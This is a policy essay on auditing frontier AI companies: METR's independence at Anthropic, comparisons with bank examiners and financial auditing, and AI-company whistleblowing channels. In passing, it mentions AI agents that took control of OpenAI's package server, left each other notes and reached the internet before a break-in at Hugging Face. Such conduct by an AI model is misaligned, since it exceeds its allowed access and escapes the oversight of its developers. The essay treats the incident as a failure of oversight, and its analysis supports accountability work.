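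There are some reasons to believe METR anyway. Its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't looking for evidence to confirm an existing view. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's agreement carries some weight because it has all the data, but as a company that sells AI, it also benefits when investors believe that its research is speeding up. Brinsa quotes METR's own view that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

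In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

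The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but not for withholding it from a parliamentary committee that would read it in confidence. This distinction is a good one because Anthropic's stated worry is that rivals will learn how to go faster, and a confidential copy would carry much less of that risk than publication if the committee could keep it secure. Byrne gave the company until December 11 to send the committee a copy.

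## Who can audit, and what makes an auditor independent?

Readers who can't see the redacted evidence have to judge METR instead, by asking who chose it, who pays for it, and what it might lose by publishing bad news. The same questions apply to anyone else who might audit a frontier developer.

| Candidate | Access | Expertise | Incentives | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit unit | Potentially everything, all year round | Knows the company; may lack AI or audit specialists | Its staff depend on the company for their pay | Whatever the board grants |
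| Nonprofit evaluator, such as METR | What the company agrees to | Strong on AI models; less practice in auditing organisations | Needs donors, and needs the company to invite it back | Can publish within the contract, or leave |
| Commercial auditor, such as Accenture | What the client agrees to | Strong on records and controls; varies on frontier AI | Wants to keep the client and perhaps sell it other services | Can refuse to endorse a claim, or resign |
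| Government body | What companies volunteer, unless a law requires more | May have secret information; competes with AI companies for staff | Answers to politicians, who may want the industry to grow | Whatever lawmakers grant |

The British AI Security Institute mostly tests models that companies choose to share with it, so it has a reason to avoid falling out with them. In the letter refusing the House of Commons committee's request, White wrote that Anthropic greatly valued its "partnership" with the British government, including its work with the institute.

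Commercial auditors may have other business with the companies they examine. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, announced a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large organisations adopt Claude. Accenture planned to train about 30,000 employees to use the model. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate, and Accenture doesn't seem to meet that condition.

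### An auditor inside the company

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan for internal audit at AI companies in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Internal audit units are already standard at banks, listed companies and public bodies.

The head of the unit, the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board, because an auditor who reported to the head of research would have to criticise the person who sets their pay. A board-approved charter gives the unit its authority and its right to see records and question staff. Under professional standards, this right should cover everything the auditors need. Because a stolen copy of a model's weights could do great harm, Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors examine the most sensitive material in sealed-off computing environments, in monitored, time-limited sessions.

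The auditors decide what to examine by working through the company's risks. Suppose the risk is that criminals use a model for a catastrophic cyberattack. The auditors trace how this could happen and where the company should be able to prevent it. They then check whether its tests measure the model's hacking ability correctly, whether its filters block dangerous answers, and whether its staff would notice an attack and contain it. The paper's sample plan allots 100 days to auditing the tests, 100 to the filters and 80 to incident response, spread over three quarters. In its sample finding, the company had deleted the relevant conversations under its normal retention rules before anyone could investigate an incident.

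An audit of the model itself gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it goes out of date quickly because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. An audit of how the company makes decisions costs less and stays valid for longer, but it can miss what staff actually do. The credit agency Equifax had a risk register and written incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, but intruders exploited known flaws it had left unpatched. Gomez and colleagues therefore think it is most valuable to audit models, the systems around them and the company's governance together.

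Internal auditors usually examine high-risk areas once a year. The paper cites an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so last year's findings may describe a model no longer in use. Auditors can start an unscheduled review after an incident, but even a rapid one takes six to eight weeks. If OpenAI had begun one on July 5, when its responders found agents in control of the package server, the review would have ended in the second half of August, more than a month after the break-in at Hugging Face. An audit that spring would have been more useful because it might have found that many test environments shared one login.

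A company can employ its internal auditors, buy the whole service from an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know how the company works and can keep sensitive information inside it, but they may audit controls they helped design unless they first spend time away from that work. An outside firm can start sooner and has more auditing experience, but the company has to share sensitive information with it. Companies can also switch between these arrangements, as the British bank Monzo did when it outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018 and then brought most of it in-house by 2024. For AI companies, Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular audits.

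Even an excellent internal audit unit can't do much for the public directly. Its reports normally go to managers and directors, who decide how to respond and whether to tell anyone else. If the directors accept a risk that the public would reject, the auditors have nobody else to tell unless they become whistleblowers. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may see such a unit as "marking one's own homework". But an outside auditor should ask for the unit's old reports, because they show when the company learned of a weakness and how long it took to fix it.

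### How independent is METR?

METR's relationship with Anthropic is a good test of outside auditors' independence, partly because METR has disclosed a lot about it.

Anthropic chose METR. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by outside assessors they select. This is an overstatement, because governments also test models and outsiders run some evaluations without a company's help. A company can benefit from choosing its evaluator even if every candidate is honest. Suppose five evaluators would judge a model's risk differently, each for respectable reasons. If the company picks the most optimistic one, the public gets an honest but unrepresentative opinion. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter therefore asks companies to bring in several organisations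 and encourage them to explain where they disagree.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious pressure. It does accept free tokens, the units of text in which companies sell the use of their models, and Gyges objects that these are worth cash. This is a fair point, but an auditor has to use a model to test it. Bot Mutiny reports that, for the assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, METR used the tokens mostly to analyse data. The bigger problem is that METR sometimes uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, which could suffer if a company cut off the supply.

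METR is funded by donors, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments over six months. It doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations that they direct, but this rule doesn't cover investors. Gyges points out that METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, funded the programme.

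Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always expected the money to reach METR but concedes he can't prove it. Even if all $10 million counts, it is only about a seventh of the $71 million total. Donors' stakes in AI companies are worth disclosing, but they are weaker evidence of influence than a fee that Anthropic could withhold.

However, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. So far this doesn't seem to have made METR timid. In May, METR publicly criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports, though it agreed that the risk was low, and in October Anthropic gave it more access. Nobody knows how Anthropic would react if METR concluded that the company should stop a launch.

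Anthropic doesn't let its evaluators own shares in the company, but ties to a competitor can also matter, since an evaluator with such ties might gain if the company it evaluates is embarrassed. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, for requiring disclosure of a competitor's stake without expressly forbidding a competitor's control. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart-disease associations are stricter about their medical guidelines, allowing an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer to join the discussion but not to vote on the recommendations concerned.

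Bak-Coleman also points out that one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the autumn assessment. The question on the AEF-1 checklist covers only staff who work for the company at the same time, so METR could correctly answer "No". The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks its authors about competing interests in the previous 48 months. A ban on everyone who has worked at an AI company would exclude many of the people who understand the technology best. Job talks during an evaluation are much easier to handle, because METR can take the person off the project.

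Personal ties are the hardest to regulate. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself. METR grew out of an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

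People in a small field tend to know each other. Friendship may help an evaluator get candid answers, but it can also make the evaluator more lenient without either friend noticing. Adding evaluators from outside this social circle to the team would probably help more than asking METR's staff to limit their friendships.

METR has gained more freedom to publish. METR (2026) wrote the first draft of its September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could then edit the text, though METR signed off the final version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic removed nothing. METR's embedded team can now publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from the redactions.

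Gyges also complains that METR is too small, with about 35 employees compared with Anthropic's thousands. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the hiring of new researchers and an experienced chief operating officer, but Gyges is still right about the scale. METR's autumn assessment took eleven weeks and covered one question, and an audit of the whole company would cover dozens.

People now treat METR as an auditor, but in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. As Gyges rightly says, METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, but its work can still make a difference. Anthropic corrected its account of how it had trained its models after METR asked for details.

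### Is METR like a bank examiner?

Much of Gyges's criticism targets Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. The comparison reasonably describes where METR's team works and how long it stays. The table checks the rest of the comparison against the rules for American bank examiners.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Resident bank examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects them? | Anthropic | The regulator |
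| Who pays? | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies tokens | The regulator, often from fees that banks must pay |
| Who can dismiss them? | Anthropic can end METR's access | The regulator; the bank can't |
| May they own shares in the company? | No, under Anthropic's criteria | No |
| May they take a job there? | Yes; one evaluator discussed a job during the assessment | Senior examiners must wait a year after leaving |
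| What about friends there? | METR discloses that staff have such ties | Regulators move lead examiners between banks every few years |
| Can they publish? | Yes, apart from redactions | Hardly anything; findings are confidential |

Bank examiners and METR's evaluators differ most in their powers. An examiner from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If the bank behaves unsafely, the agency can order it to stop, fine it or remove its executives. METR's evaluators can write a critical report or withdraw from the evaluation, but they can't force a developer to change what it does.

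A company paying for its own audit isn't always a problem. Banks fund much of their own supervision, but they can't withhold the fee from an agency they're unhappy with. Anthropic could therefore pay for its own audits without much harm if it had no say over the amount or the recipient.

The public can read METR's work, which gives it one advantage over a bank examiner. A bank's customers have to trust the regulator to act on what its examiners find.

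Legal powers and a large staff don't guarantee success. In 2012, The New York Times reported that about 110 bank examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, but none in the offices of the investment unit whose trades lost the bank about $6 billion that year. METR has six people at Anthropic, so it has to choose even more carefully where to look.

### Paying factory auditors differently in Gujarat

Most of these worries about auditors rest on plausible incentives, but the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan have also tested some of them in a field experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

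They worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Factories there that could pollute badly had to commission a yearly audit from a private firm, which measured their smoke and wastewater. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The state already certified these auditors and limited how many factories each could take on.

The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system that lasted two years. They made several changes at once:

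- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of an honest audit and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The remaining factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of the factories broke the limit on particulate matter, which includes soot and dust, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

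Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came largely from the rules and not from finding more honest auditors. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. The worst polluters made most of the reductions.

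This experiment is unusually good evidence that the way companies choose and pay auditors can corrupt an audit. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so it doesn't show clearly how much random assignment would achieve without, for example, the repeat measurements. Some of the lessons also apply to AI better than others.

The experiment gives more reason to worry about commercial auditors than about METR, which charges Anthropic nothing. A firm that depends on its clients' fees is in much the same position as the auditors under Gujarat's old system, although an AI company's evaluator may have more of a reputation to protect.

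Auditors can check some claims about AI by repeating the measurement. A second team could rerun a capability test on the same version of the model, or compare another sample of safety reviews with the access logs. But a second measurement could not easily settle whether AI caused 80% of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

Random assignment would be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, whereas only a handful of organisations can assess frontier AI well. If there were four evaluators, for example, a company assigned one at random for each audit would soon work with the same people again. It would also have to share confidential information with an evaluator it hadn't chosen and might not trust to protect it.

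Auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator that could punish or close factories, so the factories had a reason to pollute less once the auditors reported honestly. An accurate audit of an AI company may change little if nobody can act on it.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes something similar for AI, an independent clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and help fund them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the EU's AI Office held on how to judge whether evaluators are qualified and independent. Companies could introduce repeat measurements without waiting for either effort. For example, Anthropic could agree today to have a second evaluator redo a random tenth of METR's checks.

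### Who checks the auditors?

Financial auditing already had professional standards, licences and a long history when the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit, so it was partly checking its own work. Enron's chief accounting officer had worked at Andersen.

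Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Independent directors now hire and oversee a listed company's auditor. The auditor can't also do the company's internal audit or most kinds of consulting. The partner in charge of the audit must hand it over after five years. If a member of the audit team takes a top finance job at the company, the audit firm generally can't audit that company for a year.

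The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Its inspectors choose audits, read the working papers and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. In 2023, they found at least one serious deficiency in 46% of the audits they examined. That is a high figure for an experienced profession under close supervision, although the board deliberately picks many risky audits, and a deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong.

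Inspection seems to improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some of these auditors were in countries that kept the board's inspectors out. Those the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business or had serious weaknesses in its controls.

The inspectors have conflicts of interest too. The accounting firm KPMG hired a former employee of the board and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. Some of the information came from board employees who were hoping for jobs at KPMG. The firm's staff used the information to improve the paperwork for those audits before the inspections, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The case shows why an organisation should take people off a project as soon as they start discussing a job with the company they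 are assessing, although METR's evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic did nothing comparable.

AI evaluators have no equivalent of these inspections. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review it for conflicts of interest, which would be fairly cheap and help settle the argument about its friends and funders. A reviewer could also examine how evaluators protect companies' secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but outsiders have only METR's own account to rely on.

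### The hiring audits that few employers published

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the first laws to require independent audits of AI systems. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools to choose between candidates have had to get a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. The law sets no pass mark, so employers can keep using a tool that does badly in the audit.

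Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit summaries. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision, and each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. An AI audit law would have the same weakness if developers could decide which of their models it covered.

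The city also did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one that appeared not to comply. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department relied mainly on complaints, and in two years it received only two about these tools. Candidates seldom know that software has rejected them. The employer's recruiters are much more likely to know, but they could lose their jobs for reporting it.

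## How does an internal reporting channel work?

A recruiter who knows that her employer never audited its hiring software can report this to someone at the company. The outcome depends on who reads the report and whether they can identify her. Companies usually cover both points in a whistleblowing policy, but few AI companies publish theirs.

### Which policies are public?

OpenAI (2024) published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy that October. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy only for reports that it may have broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI (2026) replaced its policy in January with the current 13-page version. According to Anthropic's log, the company gave staff a revised reporting policy in February and posted it publicly in March. On December 2, Anthropic still listed this policy as current, alongside version 3.4 of the RSP, which contains the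 company's main promises about handling such reports.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published a whistleblowing policy when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) compared them. Google's general code of conduct lists places where employees and contractors can raise concerns, and forbids retaliation. Meta's code mentions a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that the institute couldn't find. xAI has stated that its employees may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Google and xAI described more of their rules in response to a questionnaire, so a company without a public policy may still have a working channel. But job applicants can't compare that channel with those at other companies, and outside experts can't point out its gaps.

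The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, campaigns for companies to publish these policies. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) still listed all three companies among those that hadn't. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, says in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that an AI company he wouldn't name responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind employees in London are frustrated by legally binding limits on what they can tell the public.

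| Clause | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Officers, employees and extended workers | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Employees and directors; apparently also research partners |
| What they can report | Misconduct; separately, business or policy decisions | Misconduct; separately, AI safety concerns | Possible breaches of the RSP |
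| Anonymous route | Integrity Line | Integrity Line | A line run through NAVEX, an outside firm |
| First recipient | A manager, HR, Legal or the line | The same, plus Compliance, which now manages the line | At first the Responsible Scaling Officer; now there is a choice |
| If the report is about the recipient | The reporter can choose someone else | The same, plus a check for conflicts of interest in misconduct cases | At first the company's president; now a board member |
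| Reply | Case by case | For misconduct, receipt within two business days and an update within 30 days | Prompt investigation; the RSP sets no deadline |
| Board | Audit Committee, for certain categories | Audit Committee or Safety and Security Committee, depending on the case | Quarterly updates on all reports |

### Deciding to report

Contractors often test models or review their answers, but they couldn't report what they see through a channel open only to employees. OpenAI lets contractors report, but asks those who work for outside firms to tell their employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. Their reports then go first to a firm that wants to keep OpenAI as a customer. Anthropic's research partners seem able to use its channel, but AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) found the exact coverage unclear.

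OpenAI asks only that people report concerns in good faith, which it defines as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. If a company demanded proof, people would keep quiet until they had it, and the company would hear about problems late. OpenAI promises to protect people who turn out to be wrong, but not those who knowingly make false reports. That exception gives innocent colleagues some protection too.

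OpenAI recommends ordinary discussion for most safety concerns, because people need a lot of context to judge them. That's sensible, but it leaves the outcome to whoever is in the conversation. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives ignored an emailed warning from two employees. A formal report would also have gone to the Compliance team, which tracks every concern it receives, so somebody besides the executives would have known about the warning and had a duty to follow it up.

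### Confidential and anonymous reports

A confidential report carries the sender's name, which the recipient promises to share only with people who need to know, while an anonymous report carries no name. Confidentiality fails if one person reveals the name, but it lets an investigator call the sender with questions. It also lets the company check later whether the sender's manager has started treating them badly, which it can't do for someone it can't identify. An anonymous reporter who loses their job may also struggle to show that the report led to the dismissal, since the employer can say it never knew who sent it.

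Another drawback of an unsigned letter is that nobody can reply to it. OpenAI warns that it might not be able to investigate a report that is too vague. Two-way anonymous messaging is meant to solve this. Typically, the sender fills in a form on an outside firm's website and gets a case number and password. An investigator posts a question there, such as which server a log came from, and the sender logs in again a few days later to answer, still without giving a name. OpenAI's Integrity Line, introduced in April 2024, allows this kind of exchange (OpenAI, 2026). If the sender never logs in again, the investigator's questions go unanswered.

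The details in a report can identify its sender even when the name is removed. If a report describes a log that only four people can read, a manager who sees the report has at least a one in four chance of guessing the sender, or one in two if two of the four were on leave that week. If one of them complained about the same problem in a meeting, the manager can easily guess who sent it. Many AI safety teams are small and specialised, so their members are often easy to identify in this way.

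An investigator can reduce the risk of exposing the sender by first asking which details would give them away. The investigator can also request more records than necessary, such as those for every deployment that month, so that the suspicious one doesn't stand out. An auditor who is already drawing a sample can add the case to it, so the managers needn't learn that anyone reported it.

In 2024, OpenAI forbade its staff to try to identify anyone who had used the line anonymously. The current policy drops that ban and instead states that the company has no way to identify an anonymous sender from metadata, the technical traces a message leaves. This is useful, but a manager could still work out the sender from the contents of the message, which the old ban was at least meant to prevent. OpenAI should restore the ban. Staff in the European Union also have a written promise that the company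 won't reveal a reporter's identity, or details that point to it, without the reporter's explicit consent unless the law requires it. AIWI notes that staff elsewhere can't tell whether they have the same protection.

People have reason to worry about retaliation. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported inside their company. That figure probably overstates the danger of internal reporting, because 75% of the commission's successful cases in 2021 also began inside the company, and an employer can't easily punish someone it doesn't know has gone to a regulator. Still, AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern is sound.

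### When the recipient is the problem

Whoever opens a report first can bury it, so that person shouldn't have a stake in the outcome. In 2024, OpenAI relied heavily on its Legal team, which ran one of the addresses for reporting concerns and answered questions about the policy. Company lawyers know how to investigate, but they also have to protect the company. Transformer pointed out that the same team would be responsible for responding on OpenAI's behalf. The 2026 version of the policy gives Compliance the central role. AIWI welcomed the change, but OpenAI hasn't explained how independent Compliance is of Legal, HR and the executives.

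Under Anthropic's RSP, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments, interprets the policy and handles reports that someone has broken it. This originally created a risk that the officer would receive a complaint about their own decision. The December 2025 policy sent such complaints to the company's president instead. Anthropic now gives staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

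The rule is a clear improvement, but an executive who also sits on the board would satisfy it. The rule also doesn't mention the chief executive, who makes the final risk decisions together with the officer. An employee who thinks both of them ignored a danger needs to be able to report it to a director from outside management.

OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct case to an investigator. This should catch an investigator who is friends with the accused, but AIWI found no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. To address this, the reporting form could include a question about whom the report concerns. If the answer is a top executive, the software could send the report to an independent director before anyone in management reads it.

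### Investigation and reply

Once a report arrives, somebody has to decide how urgent it is and who should handle it. A warning that agents have got onto the internet should be handled faster than a disputed expense claim. For misconduct at OpenAI, the investigator usually comes from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether someone broke a law or policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". This order matters because a manager who joins earlier may push for a milder version of the facts.

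Someone who reports a concern also needs an answer. In 2024, OpenAI offered feedback case by case, so they might hear nothing and conclude that nobody had read the report. In the Transformer article, a journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers writes that almost all of them had tried an official channel before they approached the media. OpenAI's new deadlines for misconduct reports should help. Investigators can't always reveal how the company disciplined someone, but they can often say what happened to the model.

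Investigators make mistakes, especially with technical evidence. An appeal to someone else would help catch them, but AIWI found no appeal process in OpenAI's policy.

OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, including isolating someone or giving them less responsibility. The definition reasonably excludes "honest feedback or performance management", but a manager who wants to punish someone will probably call the punishment performance management. For some kinds of report, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask about retaliation. Its examples of these reports are harassment, discrimination, hostile workplaces and retaliation itself, but not safety. Retaliation may come much later, such as in an annual review months after this check. A second check after the next review or bonus round would be more likely to catch it.

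### What reaches the board

Good records let someone notice a pattern across reports. Three reports about the same team may each lead to no action, but together they could justify an audit. OpenAI's staff missed such a pattern in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

Anthropic promises to document each report and the findings, and to update the board every quarter on reports of possible breaches, whether or not it has substantiated them. This keeps managers from hiding a complaint from the board by declaring it unfounded, although the board still depends on the company's summary. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly.

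OpenAI decides case by case whether to involve a board committee, and AIWI found no commitment to regular updates. The policy also doesn't describe a way for employees who disagree with the result to take a case directly to the Safety and Security Committee. Three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to that committee in October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, but OpenAI had already dismissed them.

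### Dangers that break no rule

When a report says that someone broke a rule, an investigator can compare the rule with what people did. A report is harder to handle when the person making it thinks that everyone followed the rules and the model is still dangerous. The OpenAI staff who saw agents leaving each other notes on the package server may have been in this position, since it isn't obvious that any employee had broken a rule.

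In 2024, OpenAI distinguished reports of misconduct from complaints about business or policy decisions, including launches, and referred those complaints to the teams responsible for the decisions. An employee's objection to a lawful launch would therefore have gone to the people planning it.

The current policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, such as weak monitoring and new risks from a model's abilities. A report about the agents' notes would fit. Compliance consults experts and can take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. But Compliance only tries to establish whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information, and doesn't have to judge whether the decision was good.

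OpenAI's reason is that people can disagree about safety in good faith. This is fair, since a compliance officer shouldn't overrule biologists about a biological test. But a specialist with no stake in the launch could still assess the concern in writing, and the reporter could see that assessment even if the company's leaders decided to launch anyway.

At Anthropic, staff can suggest safety improvements in a general forum or report potentially harmful uses of its services through an emergency system. According to Anthropic, the anonymous channel is specifically for possible breaches of safety commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Someone who thinks the RSP itself is too weak would have to raise that concern elsewhere.

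The anonymous channel also covers less when Anthropic loosens its policy. After version 3.0 dropped the general promise to pause, employees who thought the company should have paused could no longer report the failure to pause as a breach, except in the few situations where the RSP still promises a delay. Anthropic also sets safety goals in a public roadmap, but these are "not hard commitments", so missing one probably isn't a breach either.

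Whistleblower law has had a similar gap. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, but the risks that some AI employees feared in 2024 weren't illegal yet.

### An engineer and a missing test

Suppose an engineer maintains the software that gives staff access to new models. On Wednesday, she notices that 40 colleagues have been using a new version since Monday. The company requires a hacking test before internal use, but she can't find the results. Her manager tells her not to worry. Only four people can see both the access log and the test results.

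She has a reasonable suspicion that someone skipped the test, which is enough for a report at either company. The test may have run on another system, or someone may have approved an exception, but she doesn't need to rule these out to report it.

If an employee at OpenAI reports that a test was skipped, the handling depends on whether somebody skipped it on purpose, which she can't know. The company classes intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct, which can lead to an investigation with deadlines. It also lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework as an example of an AI safety concern. Compliance reviews such concerns with experts, in a process that OpenAI states is "not considered a formal investigation". Compliance would tell her when the review ended, but the 30-day deadline for an update appears only in the section on misconduct.

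Dividing reports by whether someone acted deliberately is awkward, because investigators normally learn this only at the end. OpenAI could treat every report of a skipped test as possible misconduct and reclassify it if the cause was a mistake. Under the current system, the engineer should mention any sign that the test was skipped deliberately.

Anthropic's RSP makes no such distinction for noncompliance reports, but the channel she needs may depend on where the requirement comes from. If the RSP requires the test, she can report anonymously or by name, and the company must investigate. If the requirement comes from another internal procedure, she may need a different channel, under policies that Anthropic hadn't published when AIWI looked in December 2025. It could be hard for her to tell which case applies. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review process before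 internal deployment, but skipping a step in it wouldn't necessarily breach the RSP. She could use the pathway for informal questions to find out.

| What happened | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A manager skipped the test on purpose | Misconduct; one of the investigation teams takes the case | An RSP investigation, if the RSP requires the test |
| A colleague forgot it | Safety concern; Compliance and experts review it | The same RSP investigation |
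| A senior officer decided that the rule didn't apply | Probably a safety concern; Compliance checks who decided and what they knew | An RSP report; if it concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, a board member receives it |
| Only a team's own checklist required the test | Probably a safety concern | The general forum, or another policy |

Anonymity won't help her much at either company. She has already asked her manager about the test, which OpenAI encourages, so the manager would probably recognise an anonymous report as hers. She may do better to report confidentially. If her manager then moved her to another project, for example, Compliance would have a dated record that she had raised the concern first.

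She should write down the name of the server and the times of the first logins, but she shouldn't copy the log to her own laptop. OpenAI treats taking documents out of its computer systems as misconduct unless the law protects doing so, and people can report such misconduct through the same Integrity Line. The investigator should save the logs immediately, before the company deletes them under its normal rules.

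Suppose the logs show that the test ran the previous Friday, but on an earlier version of the model. Someone must decide whether that satisfies the rule. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer normally interprets the RSP, so if the officer also approved the deployment, the board member should insist on a second opinion. Meanwhile, 40 people are still using the untested version. The RSP requires corrective action after the company has substantiated a report, and OpenAI's policy has no rule for what to do before then. The company should suspend access and run the test, which may take less time than finding out who was at fault.

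If nobody acts, she can go to a government agency. OpenAI's policy allows this without telling the company and refers staff to the California attorney general's hotline. Going public is harder, because OpenAI still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Under that promise, she could say she thinks the company is being careless, but she couldn't necessarily publish the log.

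## What can be learned from reporting systems in research and other industries?

The engineer who can't find the hacking test has to take her concern to the company that may have skipped it, and her manager will probably guess that she reported it. An American pilot who makes a dangerous mistake can report it to NASA, which can't punish pilots and removes their names from the reports. Older industries have had decades to work out who should receive reports. AI companies could copy some of their solutions now, but others depend on a regulator or thousands of users.

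### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain because its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

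The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme in May 1975. According to *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the FAA received no reports in the first six months, probably because it could suspend the licence of anyone who admitted a mistake. The airline pilots' union wanted reports to go to NASA, which does aviation research but enforces no rules. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976, with funding from the FAA.

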